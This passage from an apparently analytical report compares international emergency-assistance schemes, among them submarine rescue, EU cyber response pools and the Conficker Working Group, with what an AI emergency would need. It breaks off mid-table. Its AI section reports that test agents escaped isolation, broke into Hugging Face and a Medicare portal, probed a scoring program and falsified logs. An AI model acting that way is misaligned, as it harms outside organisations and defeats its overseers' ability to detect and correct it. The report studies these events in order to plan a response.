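Most accounts date the accident to 5 August, but the crew later spoke of a 76-hour ordeal, which would mean it began around midday on 4 August. The public learned of it about a day after it happened, when a crew member's wife telephoned a radio station. Critics asked why the navy had not sought help sooner. Russia still asked for help far more quickly than it had accepted it for the Kursk, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cooperation results in sub rescue*.

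Britain, the United States and Japan responded. A British transport aircraft brought a Scorpio 45, an unmanned vehicle with mechanical arms that operators steer from a ship. The Americans flew in similar vehicles and began assembling one in port. Ships and equipment were scarce there, so the American Pacific Fleet's commanders let the British use what was available to get one vehicle working as soon as possible.

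The Scorpio cut the cables on 7 August, and AS-28 surfaced at 4:26 that afternoon with an estimated four to six hours of air left. All seven people aboard walked out unaided. They would have died if Russia had taken as long to accept help as it did in 2000.

The two cases differ in more than the speed of the request. AS-28's hull was intact, its position was known, and the rescuers only had to free it. The Scorpio never docked with it, so the rescue did not test the hatch standard. The rescue is much better evidence for the value of asking for help early and having a vehicle ready to fly.

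### Help that could not reach the crew

The Argentine submarine San Juan disappeared in the South Atlantic on 15 November 2017 with 44 people aboard. The liaison office, ISMERLO, says it provided support and expertise, and a British parachute team trained to help submarine crews had joined the search by 19 November. Searchers found the wreck a year later, about 900 metres down. The office also helped after the Indonesian submarine Nanggala sank in April 2021 with 53 people aboard. Its wreck lay in pieces more than 800 metres down.

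NATO's vehicle could not have reached either submarine, and water pressure had crushed both hulls before any rescuer arrived. Leavitt reports that from 1981 to 2000, submarines had on average more than two accidents a year in which crews might have needed to escape or be rescued. Just over half happened in water less than 610 metres deep. Foreign navies can help rescue crews at those depths if the hull holds, but in deeper water they can do little more than help with the search.

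### Keeping the equipment and crews ready

France, Norway and Britain jointly own the NATO Submarine Rescue System, which replaced the LR5 in 2008. It weighs 350 tonnes and is kept ready to fly anywhere immediately, according to the Royal Navy's *Submarine rescuers practise critical skills* (2025). A small unmanned vehicle goes down first with food, water and medicine, which can keep the crew alive until the larger rescue vehicle arrives. Italy is adding its own system, which began sea trials in October 2026 (Peruzzi, *Italian Navy Integrates SAVER Submarine Rescue Suite Aboard OSV Tritone*, 2026).

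NATO holds a large rescue exercise, Dynamic Monarch, every three years and invites navies from outside the alliance. Spain will host the next one in autumn 2027, according to Europa Press' *La Armada pone a prueba su capacidad de rescate submarino* (2026). In the years between, a smaller exercise called Dynamic Minotaur tests the host country's command arrangements, from the alert until the rescue equipment reaches the quay.

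In April 2026 Türkiye linked its own exercise to Dynamic Minotaur. Mersin Time's *Kurtaran-2026 tatbikatı* (2026) reports that the Turkish exercise involved about 1,000 people and 16 ships, including three submarines. Turkish rescue ships brought crews up from submarines resting on the seabed, and 21 people from 13 countries observed. This was good practice for the Turkish navy but a weaker test of whether it could rescue a foreign crew.

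### Protecting secrets during a rescue

Navies hide where their submarines are and how those submarines work, and a rescue could expose both. The technical secrets are easier to protect. Rescuers need the hatch's dimensions and a way to contact the crew, but not how quietly the submarine runs. Leavitt argues that the data a navy must share would reveal no military secrets. Rescuers can also work from outside the hull, and the submarine's own navy decides where they may go.

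Russia used that control at the Kursk. It confined the Norwegian divers to the stern, around the escape hatch and a nearby valve, and they protested that the limits were delaying them. When teams returned in October to recover bodies, Norwegians cut holes in the hull, but only Russians went inside, where they also removed secret documents.

A submarine's position is harder to keep secret, because nobody can rescue the crew without knowing where the submarine is. The Kursk carried a buoy meant to float up and mark its position. Russian officers had disabled the buoy on an earlier mission for fear that it would come loose and reveal the submarine to the American fleet. After the explosions, the navy took more than 16 hours to find the wreck. At Kamchatka, by contrast, Russia let a foreign crew steer a vehicle up to its underwater listening equipment.

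### What remains of cooperation with Russia

Russia once took part fully. In 2008 it belonged to the working group behind the liaison office and joined that year's NATO exercise. According to Leavitt, its part in the 2011 exercise included a docking with an American rescue system.

NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea. Unlike the space agencies in the Charter, which still handled each other's emergency calls in 2024, the navies involved plan for war against each other. The liaison office still offers help to all nations, but its register is closed to the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia keeps its entries up to date. It is also unclear whether Moscow would ask for help or how NATO governments would respond. The physical compatibility is more durable, since a hatch that fitted an American rescue vehicle in 2011 should still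 fit one today if the Russian navy has maintained it.

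## How states and companies pool responders to cyber attacks

People who respond to a cyber attack usually have to work inside the victim's network, whereas foreign rescuers can save a submarine's crew from outside the hull. Responders read the network's logs, trace how the intruders got in and remove the software the intruders left behind. They can do much of this from another country, without the aircraft and ships that a submarine rescue needs. This work is also technically closer than anything else existing mechanisms do to stopping an AI system that has spread to other people's computers.

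### Companies on call for the European Union

The EU contracts private security companies in advance to help with serious attacks. Their services make up the EU Cybersecurity Reserve under the *Cyber Solidarity Act* (Regulation 2025/38, 2025). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took charge of the Reserve in August 2025 and expected it to be working by the end of that year, according to MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025). Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, counts 47 providers.

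Companies can commit a set amount of expert time and provide any hours not spent responding to attacks as other services, such as training or exercises. The EU therefore gets services for its money even in a year with few attacks, whereas IEA members may pay to store oil for a decade without releasing any.

Requests to the Reserve come from the cyber crisis authorities and incident response teams of EU countries, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, and similar authorities in approved non-EU countries. A company under attack cannot make a request itself. Within EU countries, responders may help only organisations in critical sectors, such as health and energy. The requesting body must describe the incident's likely effects, including any risk to other countries, and the help it needs. It must also be doing what it can with its own resources. This condition discourages governments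 from neglecting their own teams, but it could delay a request while officials show that they have tried.

ENISA assesses requests from EU countries and institutions and must answer within 48 hours of submission. This is stricter than the vaccine committee's two-day deadline, which starts only once an application is complete. But ENISA may refuse a request, and the Act sets no deadline for responders to start work. Companies only have to show that they can help "within a short timeframe".

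When requests compete, ENISA and the European Commission weigh the scale of each incident, the importance of the affected organisation, the likely damage, the risk of spread across borders and the user's own efforts to respond. If two requests rank equally, a member state's request has priority.

The company and the authority it helps also need an agreement, based on an ENISA template, that covers liability. The Commission, ENISA and the authority are not contractually liable for damage the services cause to third parties. By contrast, Article 10 of the Assistance Convention makes the requesting state responsible for most such claims. The Act does not cover non-contractual claims, so a patient harmed because a responder shut down the wrong hospital system would have to rely on national law.

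The Reserve has a budget of €36 million over three years, according to the European Commission. That is €12 million a year, or about €440,000 for each of the 27 member states, before counting EU institutions and partner countries. This is only enough to supplement national teams, which is all the Act intends. The Act also provides grants for EU countries that send their own experts to help another member. In justified cases, a grant can cover costs incurred before the application, so a government need not wait for the paperwork before sending its team.

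### Access for non-EU countries, and use so far

A non-EU country can use the Reserve only if it has a suitable agreement with the Digital Europe Programme, the EU fund that pays for the Reserve. Every year the Commission checks whether the country is keeping to the agreement, whether it has prepared adequately for attacks and whether helping it fits the EU's foreign policy. The Council, which represents EU governments, can then authorise support for up to a year and can withdraw the authorisation at any time. Once a country has access, the Commission assesses its requests and must answer "without undue delay", with no 48-hour limit.

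Ukraine gained access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve in June 2026. The Council approved the decision on 15 June, four weeks after the date of the draft, according to Telecompaper's *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve*. That is well within the eight weeks that the Act sets as a norm, but it would be far too long during an attack. Ukraine can now ask for help without waiting for another political decision. The authorisation will lapse after a year unless the Council renews it.

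Moldova already had access to the Reserve. Help Net Security's *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks* (2026) dates Moldova's admission to 2024, but the Act took effect only in February 2025, so the Reserve cannot have helped Moldova before then.

There is very little public evidence of how the Reserve has performed. In May 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* that Moldova was the only non-EU country to have benefited so far. "Benefited" may mean that Moldova received help, or only that it was eligible. ENISA said it could not disclose which services it had provided or to whom. The Commission's first evaluation of the Act is due by 5 February 2027.

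### Experts lent by governments

Lithuania leads a smaller scheme, the Cyber Rapid Response Teams, in which governments lend their own specialists. It is part of PESCO, a framework for defence cooperation among EU countries, and has been operational since 2019, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. In early 2022 six countries took part, and a team typically had 8 to 12 experts, according to the European Defence Agency's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation* (2022). By late 2025 twelve countries had joined and the team had 20 to 22 experts. The teams can help participating countries, EU institutions, EU military missions and partner countries.

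| Date | Place | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Ukraine | Activation after a Ukrainian request; travel postponed |
| November 2022 | Moldova | Search for weaknesses in computer systems |
| March 2023 | EU military training mission in Mozambique | The same |
| May 2024 | Moldova | The same |
| October 2024 | Moldova | The same, during an election and a referendum |
| June 2026 | Armenia | Support during parliamentary elections |

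Ukraine made its request during a series of cyber attacks. PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security* (2024) reports that a team was ready to leave in less than 24 hours. Its experts were due in Ukraine on 24 February, the day Russia invaded, and the participating countries postponed the trip. Tech Monitor judged that the help might have come too late to make much difference. The team's quick activation was of little use once its experts could not travel safely, although the participating countries said they were considering other ways to help.

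In October 2024 Moldova's cyber security service asked for help for a presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU. Experts from eight countries studied the computer systems, then worked with Moldovan colleagues to test them for weaknesses, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team (CRRT) concludes deployment* (2024). The mission to Armenia, which also had experts from eight countries, was the largest yet, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *ES Kiberreaģēšanas vienība noslēdz operāciju Armēnijas Republikas kiberdrošības atbalstam*.

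An election has a known date, so governments can choose experts and arrange access weeks ahead. PESCO's criteria for the project's success include reacting successfully to a cyber incident. But the published deployments are much better evidence that the teams can prepare a friendly government for an attack than that they can stop one under way.

### The Conficker worm

In 2009 companies, researchers and internet registries fought the Conficker worm together without a treaty, a budget or paid staff of their own. Conficker had appeared in November 2008, exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier, but many computer owners had not installed the fix. For most of 20 November, one research institute's sensors recorded about 3,000 computers an hour trying to break in. By nine the next morning they were recording 115,000 an hour, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker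 Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. A mechanism that took 48 hours to answer a request could not have contained the worm's initial spread.

Each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses a day and tried to contact them for instructions, so the worm's author only had to register one address to send them. Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists, which let them predict the addresses and register them first. The infected computers then contacted the researchers' servers instead, which revealed where the infections were.

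The security company FireEye had tried this in late 2008 against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. It kept control for about two weeks, until it could not afford to continue and the criminals took the network back. To keep costs down this time, Neustar, the company that managed addresses ending in .biz, asked ICANN, which coordinates internet names worldwide, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed.

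Members of what became the Conficker Working Group began coordinating on an email list in late January 2009. In early February many of the key people happened to be at a conference in Atlanta on threats to the internet's address system, and they organised the group there. By 12 February they had registered every address the Conficker worm would generate over the next ten days. China's registry quickly agreed to block addresses ending in .cn, though some had worried about getting China to cooperate.

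The author responded with a new version. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 addresses a day under 116 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to work with all the national registries in an emergency and had to use whatever contacts it could find. Some registries wanted a court order before blocking addresses that already had owners. A few said the plan would break their national rules, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked all the addresses.

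Blocking works only if defenders make almost no mistakes. If they overlook one address in 10,000, they miss one about every 40 days when there are 250 addresses a day, but five a day when there are 50,000. Each computer with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000, so if it chose them at random, about 1 per cent of those computers would try any given missed address that day. With an older version, all of them could try it. In March 2009 the group failed to register two or three addresses (the study gives both numbers), and more computers downloaded the new version. Nearly a million upgraded in all.

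Some addresses on the worm's lists already belonged to legitimate websites. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it before infected computers could overload its site. Registries also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake, though the group soon restored them. The errors were rare, but private organisations were closing websites around the world without oversight from any regulator.

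### What the Conficker group achieved

All but one of the members interviewed thought the group had succeeded, at least partly, in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. Their opinion deserves some caution, because the study relied on interviews with 15 participants, who also reviewed the draft. The new version of the worm could also pass instructions directly from one infected computer to another, and on 8 April the worm's author used this route to install other malicious software. The author could therefore still reach some computers despite the blocking, and may have chosen not to do anything worse with them.

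The group's clearest failure was that it did not clean the infected computers. At least five million still carried the worm when the study was written. The owners were scattered around the world, and members contacted internet providers mainly through personal connections. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who later led the group, argued in a Canadian newspaper that laws against running programs on someone's computer without permission had stopped defenders from releasing a cure. No one had identified the worm's author either, although Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward.

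### Lessons about improvised cooperation

None of the members interviewed recommended a permanent organisation for all cyber threats, since each threat calls for different people. They wanted shared tools that a new group could use immediately, including secure communications, vetted contacts and rules on data. They also recommended hiring two or three staff, because volunteers with full-time jobs struggled to double-check the lists. Their most common advice to their earlier selves was to prepare for a long effort, because many had burned out. The recommendations include both a formal decision procedure and consensus without hierarchy, which could easily conflict in an emergency.

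Most of the group's core members already knew each other, and one estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the names would recur in similar efforts. Relying on existing ties made trust easier at the start, but it left out useful people. One researcher joined more than a month late because nobody had invited him. Members of the US government's cyber response team joined the mailing list only in mid-March, and most participants who commented on information sharing with the government complained that information flowed to it but not back.

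Members disagreed about whether they could have handled two such threats at once. One thought that Zeus, another malicious program, had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

ICANN made part of the improvised response permanent. It created a formal procedure for waiving fees and began arranging a security contact for every national registry. ICANN's own review (2010) describes early attempts to apply the lessons to future attacks on the address system.

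### Responders with other employers and customers

Companies employ many of the people who can stop a cyber attack and own many of the systems that attacks involve. Nobody could give orders to the Conficker group's volunteers, because they would have left. Registries spent a lot of staff time on blocking addresses, and by 2010 some said they would no longer do it for the newer version of Conficker. Members also competed for business, and some security companies wanted to sell cleanup services or data about infected computers, which could conflict with the common effort.

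The EU deals with part of this problem by paying companies in advance. Its contracts give it a stronger claim on private help than RANET has. Under RANET, governments certify companies' equipment but may still decline to send it. But the EU's €12 million a year, divided among 47 providers, is only about €255,000 each. If a large attack also hit the providers' regular customers, the Reserve would have to compete for help with customers whose contracts are much larger.

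Governments must also decide which companies to trust. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* describes a check on who owns or controls each provider. EU rules allow companies controlled from other countries to join only if the Reserve might otherwise lack necessary skills and the security risk is proportionate. This restriction reduces the risk of foreign spying, but it could exclude the people who know the attacked software best. For example, Microsoft and several other leading members of the Conficker group were American.

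### Victims' fear of exposure

Responders need to see a network's weaknesses to repair it. A company may fear that customers or competitors will learn of them, and a government may fear that a foreign team will remember how to get in. *The Cyber Solidarity Act*, a legal study of the regulation, argues that EU solidarity must be balanced against governments' powers over their own national security.

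Under the Act, companies that supply responders must protect confidential information and guard against conflicts of interest. Their responders need security clearance if a member state requires it. ENISA may review a serious incident only with the approval of the countries concerned, and it must make the data anonymous if they ask. But requesting help involves some disclosure, because the authority must give ENISA information about the affected organisation, and a member state must tell the network of national response teams that it has made a request. A company that wants to keep an attack quiet may therefore prefer to hire responders itself.

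The Conficker group had a similar problem with the data it collected. The addresses of infected computers helped researchers track the worm, but criminals could have used them to find easy targets. Members stored much of the data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which they regarded as neutral, and agreed on who could see it. China collected its own data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group.

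## What an AI emergency would need, and what exists in late 2026

The people who fought the Conficker worm could work out which addresses it would contact next. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, is much harder to predict, and even the company running it may not know what the agent is doing. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of two other organisations. OpenAI found out days later in one case and weeks later in the other. Neither intrusion became the kind of emergency governments fear, but both show how long the basic steps of a response can take.

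### Five tasks and who can perform them

If an AI system were causing harm in several countries, responders would have at least five tasks. The table shows what each kind of organisation could contribute.

| Task | Developer | Cloud company | Network operator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find where the system runs | Logs from its own servers | Customer records and machine activity | Traffic between addresses | Court orders and intelligence |
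| Suspend accounts and computing capacity | Can cut off a model that it hosts | Can stop rented machines | Can block traffic | Can order these steps on its own territory |
| Warn and repair affected systems | Can explain how the system behaves | Can alert customers | Can alert subscribers | Response teams and public warnings |
| Preserve evidence | The system's instructions and messages | Copies of disks and memory | Traffic records | Can forbid deletion |
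| Restore services | A safe version of the model | Spare capacity and backups | Connections | Can decide who comes first |

A developer can usually monitor a model on its own servers. If someone has stolen the model, or the developer has released it for anyone to download, the developer may see nothing, and cloud companies have to do most of the searching. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND, 2025) identifies open-source models as a particular problem for detection and recommends that governments track computing resources. Some harm leaves no trace with any developer. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) gives the example of state-run influence campaigns that only intelligence services and investigative journalists detected.

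Suspending accounts is fast once somebody knows which ones to suspend. But if copies are running in five countries, five governments have to give the order, and the system keeps running until the last one does. Gruetzemacher names five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. He also distinguishes containing a system from eliminating the threat. If governments reconnect everything when a hostile system has only been contained, it may start again from dormant copies on scattered devices. Countries would therefore have to agree on when to lift the restrictions as well as when to impose them.

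Shutting down a data centre can hurt people who have nothing to do with the emergency. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) describes how attacks on large data centres in the Gulf during the hostilities of June 2026 caused outages that spread through banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A deliberate shutdown would be more orderly, but a government that ordered one could still cut off hospitals and banks abroad.

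The organisations that own the affected systems have to do most of the repairs, with help from national response teams or, in Europe, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. They need to know how the AI system got in, and the developer may be the only one who can tell them. Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the system, because switching off a computer erases its working memory. Somebody has to decide in advance whether technicians should copy the memory first, even though the harm would continue for a few more minutes.

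Recovery can take longest. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four layers: containing the incident, regaining control, returning the technology to its earlier state and undoing the effects on society. A bank might reopen its payment system in a day but spend months dealing with customers whose data leaked.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real platform while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. The date comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

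| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports |

OpenAI discovered that its agents were behind the intrusion nine days after it started. The intrusion had been public knowledge for the last four of those days. Both companies are based in the United States, so neither a border nor slow diplomacy caused the delay. Hugging Face could see the intrusion and OpenAI knew about the test, but it took time for anyone to connect the two.

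METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. An investigator at Hugging Face could hardly have guessed this from the intrusion alone, which could just as easily have come from criminals or a foreign intelligence service.

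A request to all the large developers to check their own tests might have led to OpenAI sooner. It might also have turned up nothing at first, because the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters. For others to rely on the developers' answers, the developers would need records that their agents cannot alter.

### The Australian Medicare portal

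An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. VOA calls the event a breach of a government health data portal.

OpenAI took longer to detect the access than to notify the government, whatever the exact day of discovery. If it found the access on 1 August, detection took 44 days and notification another 40. If it found the access on 31 August, detection took 74 days and notification another 10.

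The delay before discovery depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own agents, and no agreement between governments would have shortened it directly. But after discovery, OpenAI had information the Australian authorities needed. A company may reasonably take a few days to confirm what happened before it alarms a foreign government, but ten days is a long time to leave the owner of a health portal without a warning. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by at least a week, and perhaps by more than five weeks.

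### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two weeks after OpenAI's notice to Australia, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about such events. On 25 September, the White House announced plans for a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two countries also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

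星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and of reaching a common view on major risks such as runaway agents. The announcement was much less specific. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

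The main exchanges since then have been these:

- On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way of alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.
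- After the talks, Trump said minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what they would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.
- On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

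Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue's first meeting, held in the United States in September. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date for the next round.

This is a notification regime at an early stage. The published terms do not commit either country to lend experts, switch off machines or let in the other's investigators, but notification could still prevent a dangerous mistake. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would then assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack.

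The Hugging Face dates suggest how hard that would be. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had used the channel on 16 July. The American official could have said only that the government knew of no attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. A denial corrected four days later might calm things down or look like a lie, depending on how much the two sides trusted each other.

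Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare access would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

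A low threshold gives earlier warnings but means admitting to more embarrassing failures. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

### Company promises and national institutes

Four days after the summit announcement, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force.

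The accord would help before an emergency, if an auditor noticed that a company's test agents could reach the open internet or that nobody was reading their logs. This could be valuable, since both of the 2026 cases began inside a company. But the accord does not provide a channel for warning other countries or pool anything for use in an emergency. Governments also cannot rely on it in an emergency, because a company that ignored the accord would face no penalty under it.

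Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to test advanced models, and these institutes cooperate through an international network. Chatham House describes their joint work on benchmarks, evaluations and testing. Some institutes have agreements with leading AI developers that give them access other public bodies lack. In an emergency, they would be among the few government offices whose staff already knew the models and the people who built them.

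However, the network currently does research. It neither sends official warnings nor takes action, though its members' contacts would probably help anyone who had to do either. Chatham House recommends giving the institutes formal crisis roles and the money to carry them out, but notes that politicians would first have to settle the institutes' rivalries with other national authorities.

### Laws that require companies to report

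Reporting laws come closest to dealing with the second delay in the Medicare case. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting deadlines in Europe and the United States.

| Rule | Deadline | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
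| The same | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Safety incident |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models who do not sign it must show in another way that they comply with the binding law behind the code. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

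China's guidance addresses emergencies more explicitly. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee, updated that September, classify incidents at generative AI services into ten types and four levels of severity, and cover what companies should do before, during and after an incident. Zhang and colleagues think the rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

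Under all these rules, warnings go to the authorities that made the rules. A report to California reaches an Australian health ministry only if an official decides to pass it on. The United States also has no comprehensive federal AI law, so if Beijing called the hotline, the federal government might have to rely on what companies choose to tell it or on reports to individual states.

Some serious incidents may not have to be reported. Gomez and colleagues find that, in most cases, both the EU's AI Act and the Californian law require a report only after harm has occurred. A developer whose model has been stolen can see the theft but not what the thief does with the model, so by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent more. The paper identifies one category in the Californian law that doesn't require confirmed harm, covering cases where a model deceives its developer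 to get around controls. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face case might fit that category, but an agent that quietly entered a health portal might not.

One argument for requiring reports only after harm has occurred is that companies reporting every odd test result would flood a small office with messages, and officials could miss the one that mattered. Public health deals with this problem by naming a few events that are always urgent. Under the WHO's rules, for example, countries must notify it of even a single case of smallpox.

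### Proposals for deciding when to act together

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want governments to consider compulsory incident reports and to protect employees who raise concerns. Developers would write their own escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Joint action by states would mostly consist of sharing information and coordinating, together with companies and the AI institutes. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so the early steps matter most.

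Gomez and colleagues go further and propose a test for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Officials would work through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does it fall in an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, did someone steal a model, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation.
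4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. Has it caused harm in the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The test can result in escalation (meaning that countries need to coordinate), an alert, or no international action. The researchers tried it on ten real and adapted incidents. Five resulted in escalation, two in an alert and three in no international action. The test worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to an AI system.

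Under the third criterion, the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have called for escalation as soon as OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July. Before then, nobody had the facts to apply the criterion. Gomez and colleagues found more generally that a trigger works only if somebody has the necessary data and everyone agrees on what the words mean. The criterion for loss of control may also be hard to apply consistently, because the only such case among the ten ended as an alert.

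States would have to agree on definitions, compatible reporting formats and rules for sharing data between countries and companies. Officials can use the test to decide when to call each other, but it does not set out who would then do what. The researchers also designed the criteria and chose the incidents themselves, so a trial by officials from several governments would better show whether people reach the same answer under pressure.

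### Proposals for experts, shutdowns and a treaty

Chatham House's plan for rapid-response teams is the closest published proposal to a joint-action mechanism. The teams, made up of technical experts from several countries, would diagnose the threat, help stop it from spreading and coordinate the response. The institutes' network would host them, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. Governments would also prepare emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions, including powers to demand data quickly and to temporarily limit a system's operation. Countries would investigate causes together, and poorer states could use shared forensic and monitoring centres.

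Companies would build in two kinds of technical control. Circuit breakers stop a model from producing certain dangerous outputs, and kill switches shut down or pause the system. Both are useful only while the system runs where the developer can reach it.

Starting with allies is practical because their experts already work together and their governments can share secrets. But it leaves out China, where many advanced models are developed and run. A team from allied institutes could advise a Chinese data centre by telephone if Beijing asked, but the plan provides no way to get access if it did not. Chatham House proposes keeping diplomatic back-channels open for such cases and thinks neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland could host negotiations.

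Gruetzemacher focuses on what governments would switch off, depending on the severity of the incident. At the lowest level, operators isolate particular systems or use automatic kill switches. At the next, governments shut down parts of national networks and deny the system computing power. At the highest, several countries jointly close facilities, cut cross-border connections and, against a hostile system, may shut down electricity even though this would do catastrophic harm to their own populations. He thinks governments could install automatic breakers for accidental failures now, with fairly little political difficulty. The highest level would be far harder to prepare for, because each government would have to decide beforehand how much harm to its own people it would accept on another country's evidence.

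Stauffacher, writing for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes that states negotiate a binding agreement limited to the most extreme risks, which are loss of control over the most advanced systems and the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The agreement would cover models that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations to train and showed abilities well beyond earlier systems. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold periodically. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and common formats for incident reports, and keep full control of everything else.

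Poorer countries would get access to computing power and open models in return, because Stauffacher expects most governments to reject a treaty that only protects those already ahead. That bargain could bring in many more states than an allied team would. But the treaty is mainly meant to govern dangerous systems before an emergency. It provides for joint rules, standards and help with building national capacity, and a government facing a runaway system would still need somewhere to turn for emergency help. Stauffacher also acknowledges that capable models are spreading from large data centres to smaller devices, where treaty inspectors and response teams would have difficulty finding them.

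## Which design features an AI mechanism could borrow

Governments that wanted to act together in an AI emergency could borrow parts of a mechanism from arrangements that already exist for other emergencies. The table compares the six kinds of arrangement, using the EU's reserve as the example of the cyber pools.

| Working part | Nuclear assistance | Emergency oil | Satellite images | Vaccine stockpiles | Submarine rescue | EU Cybersecurity Reserve |
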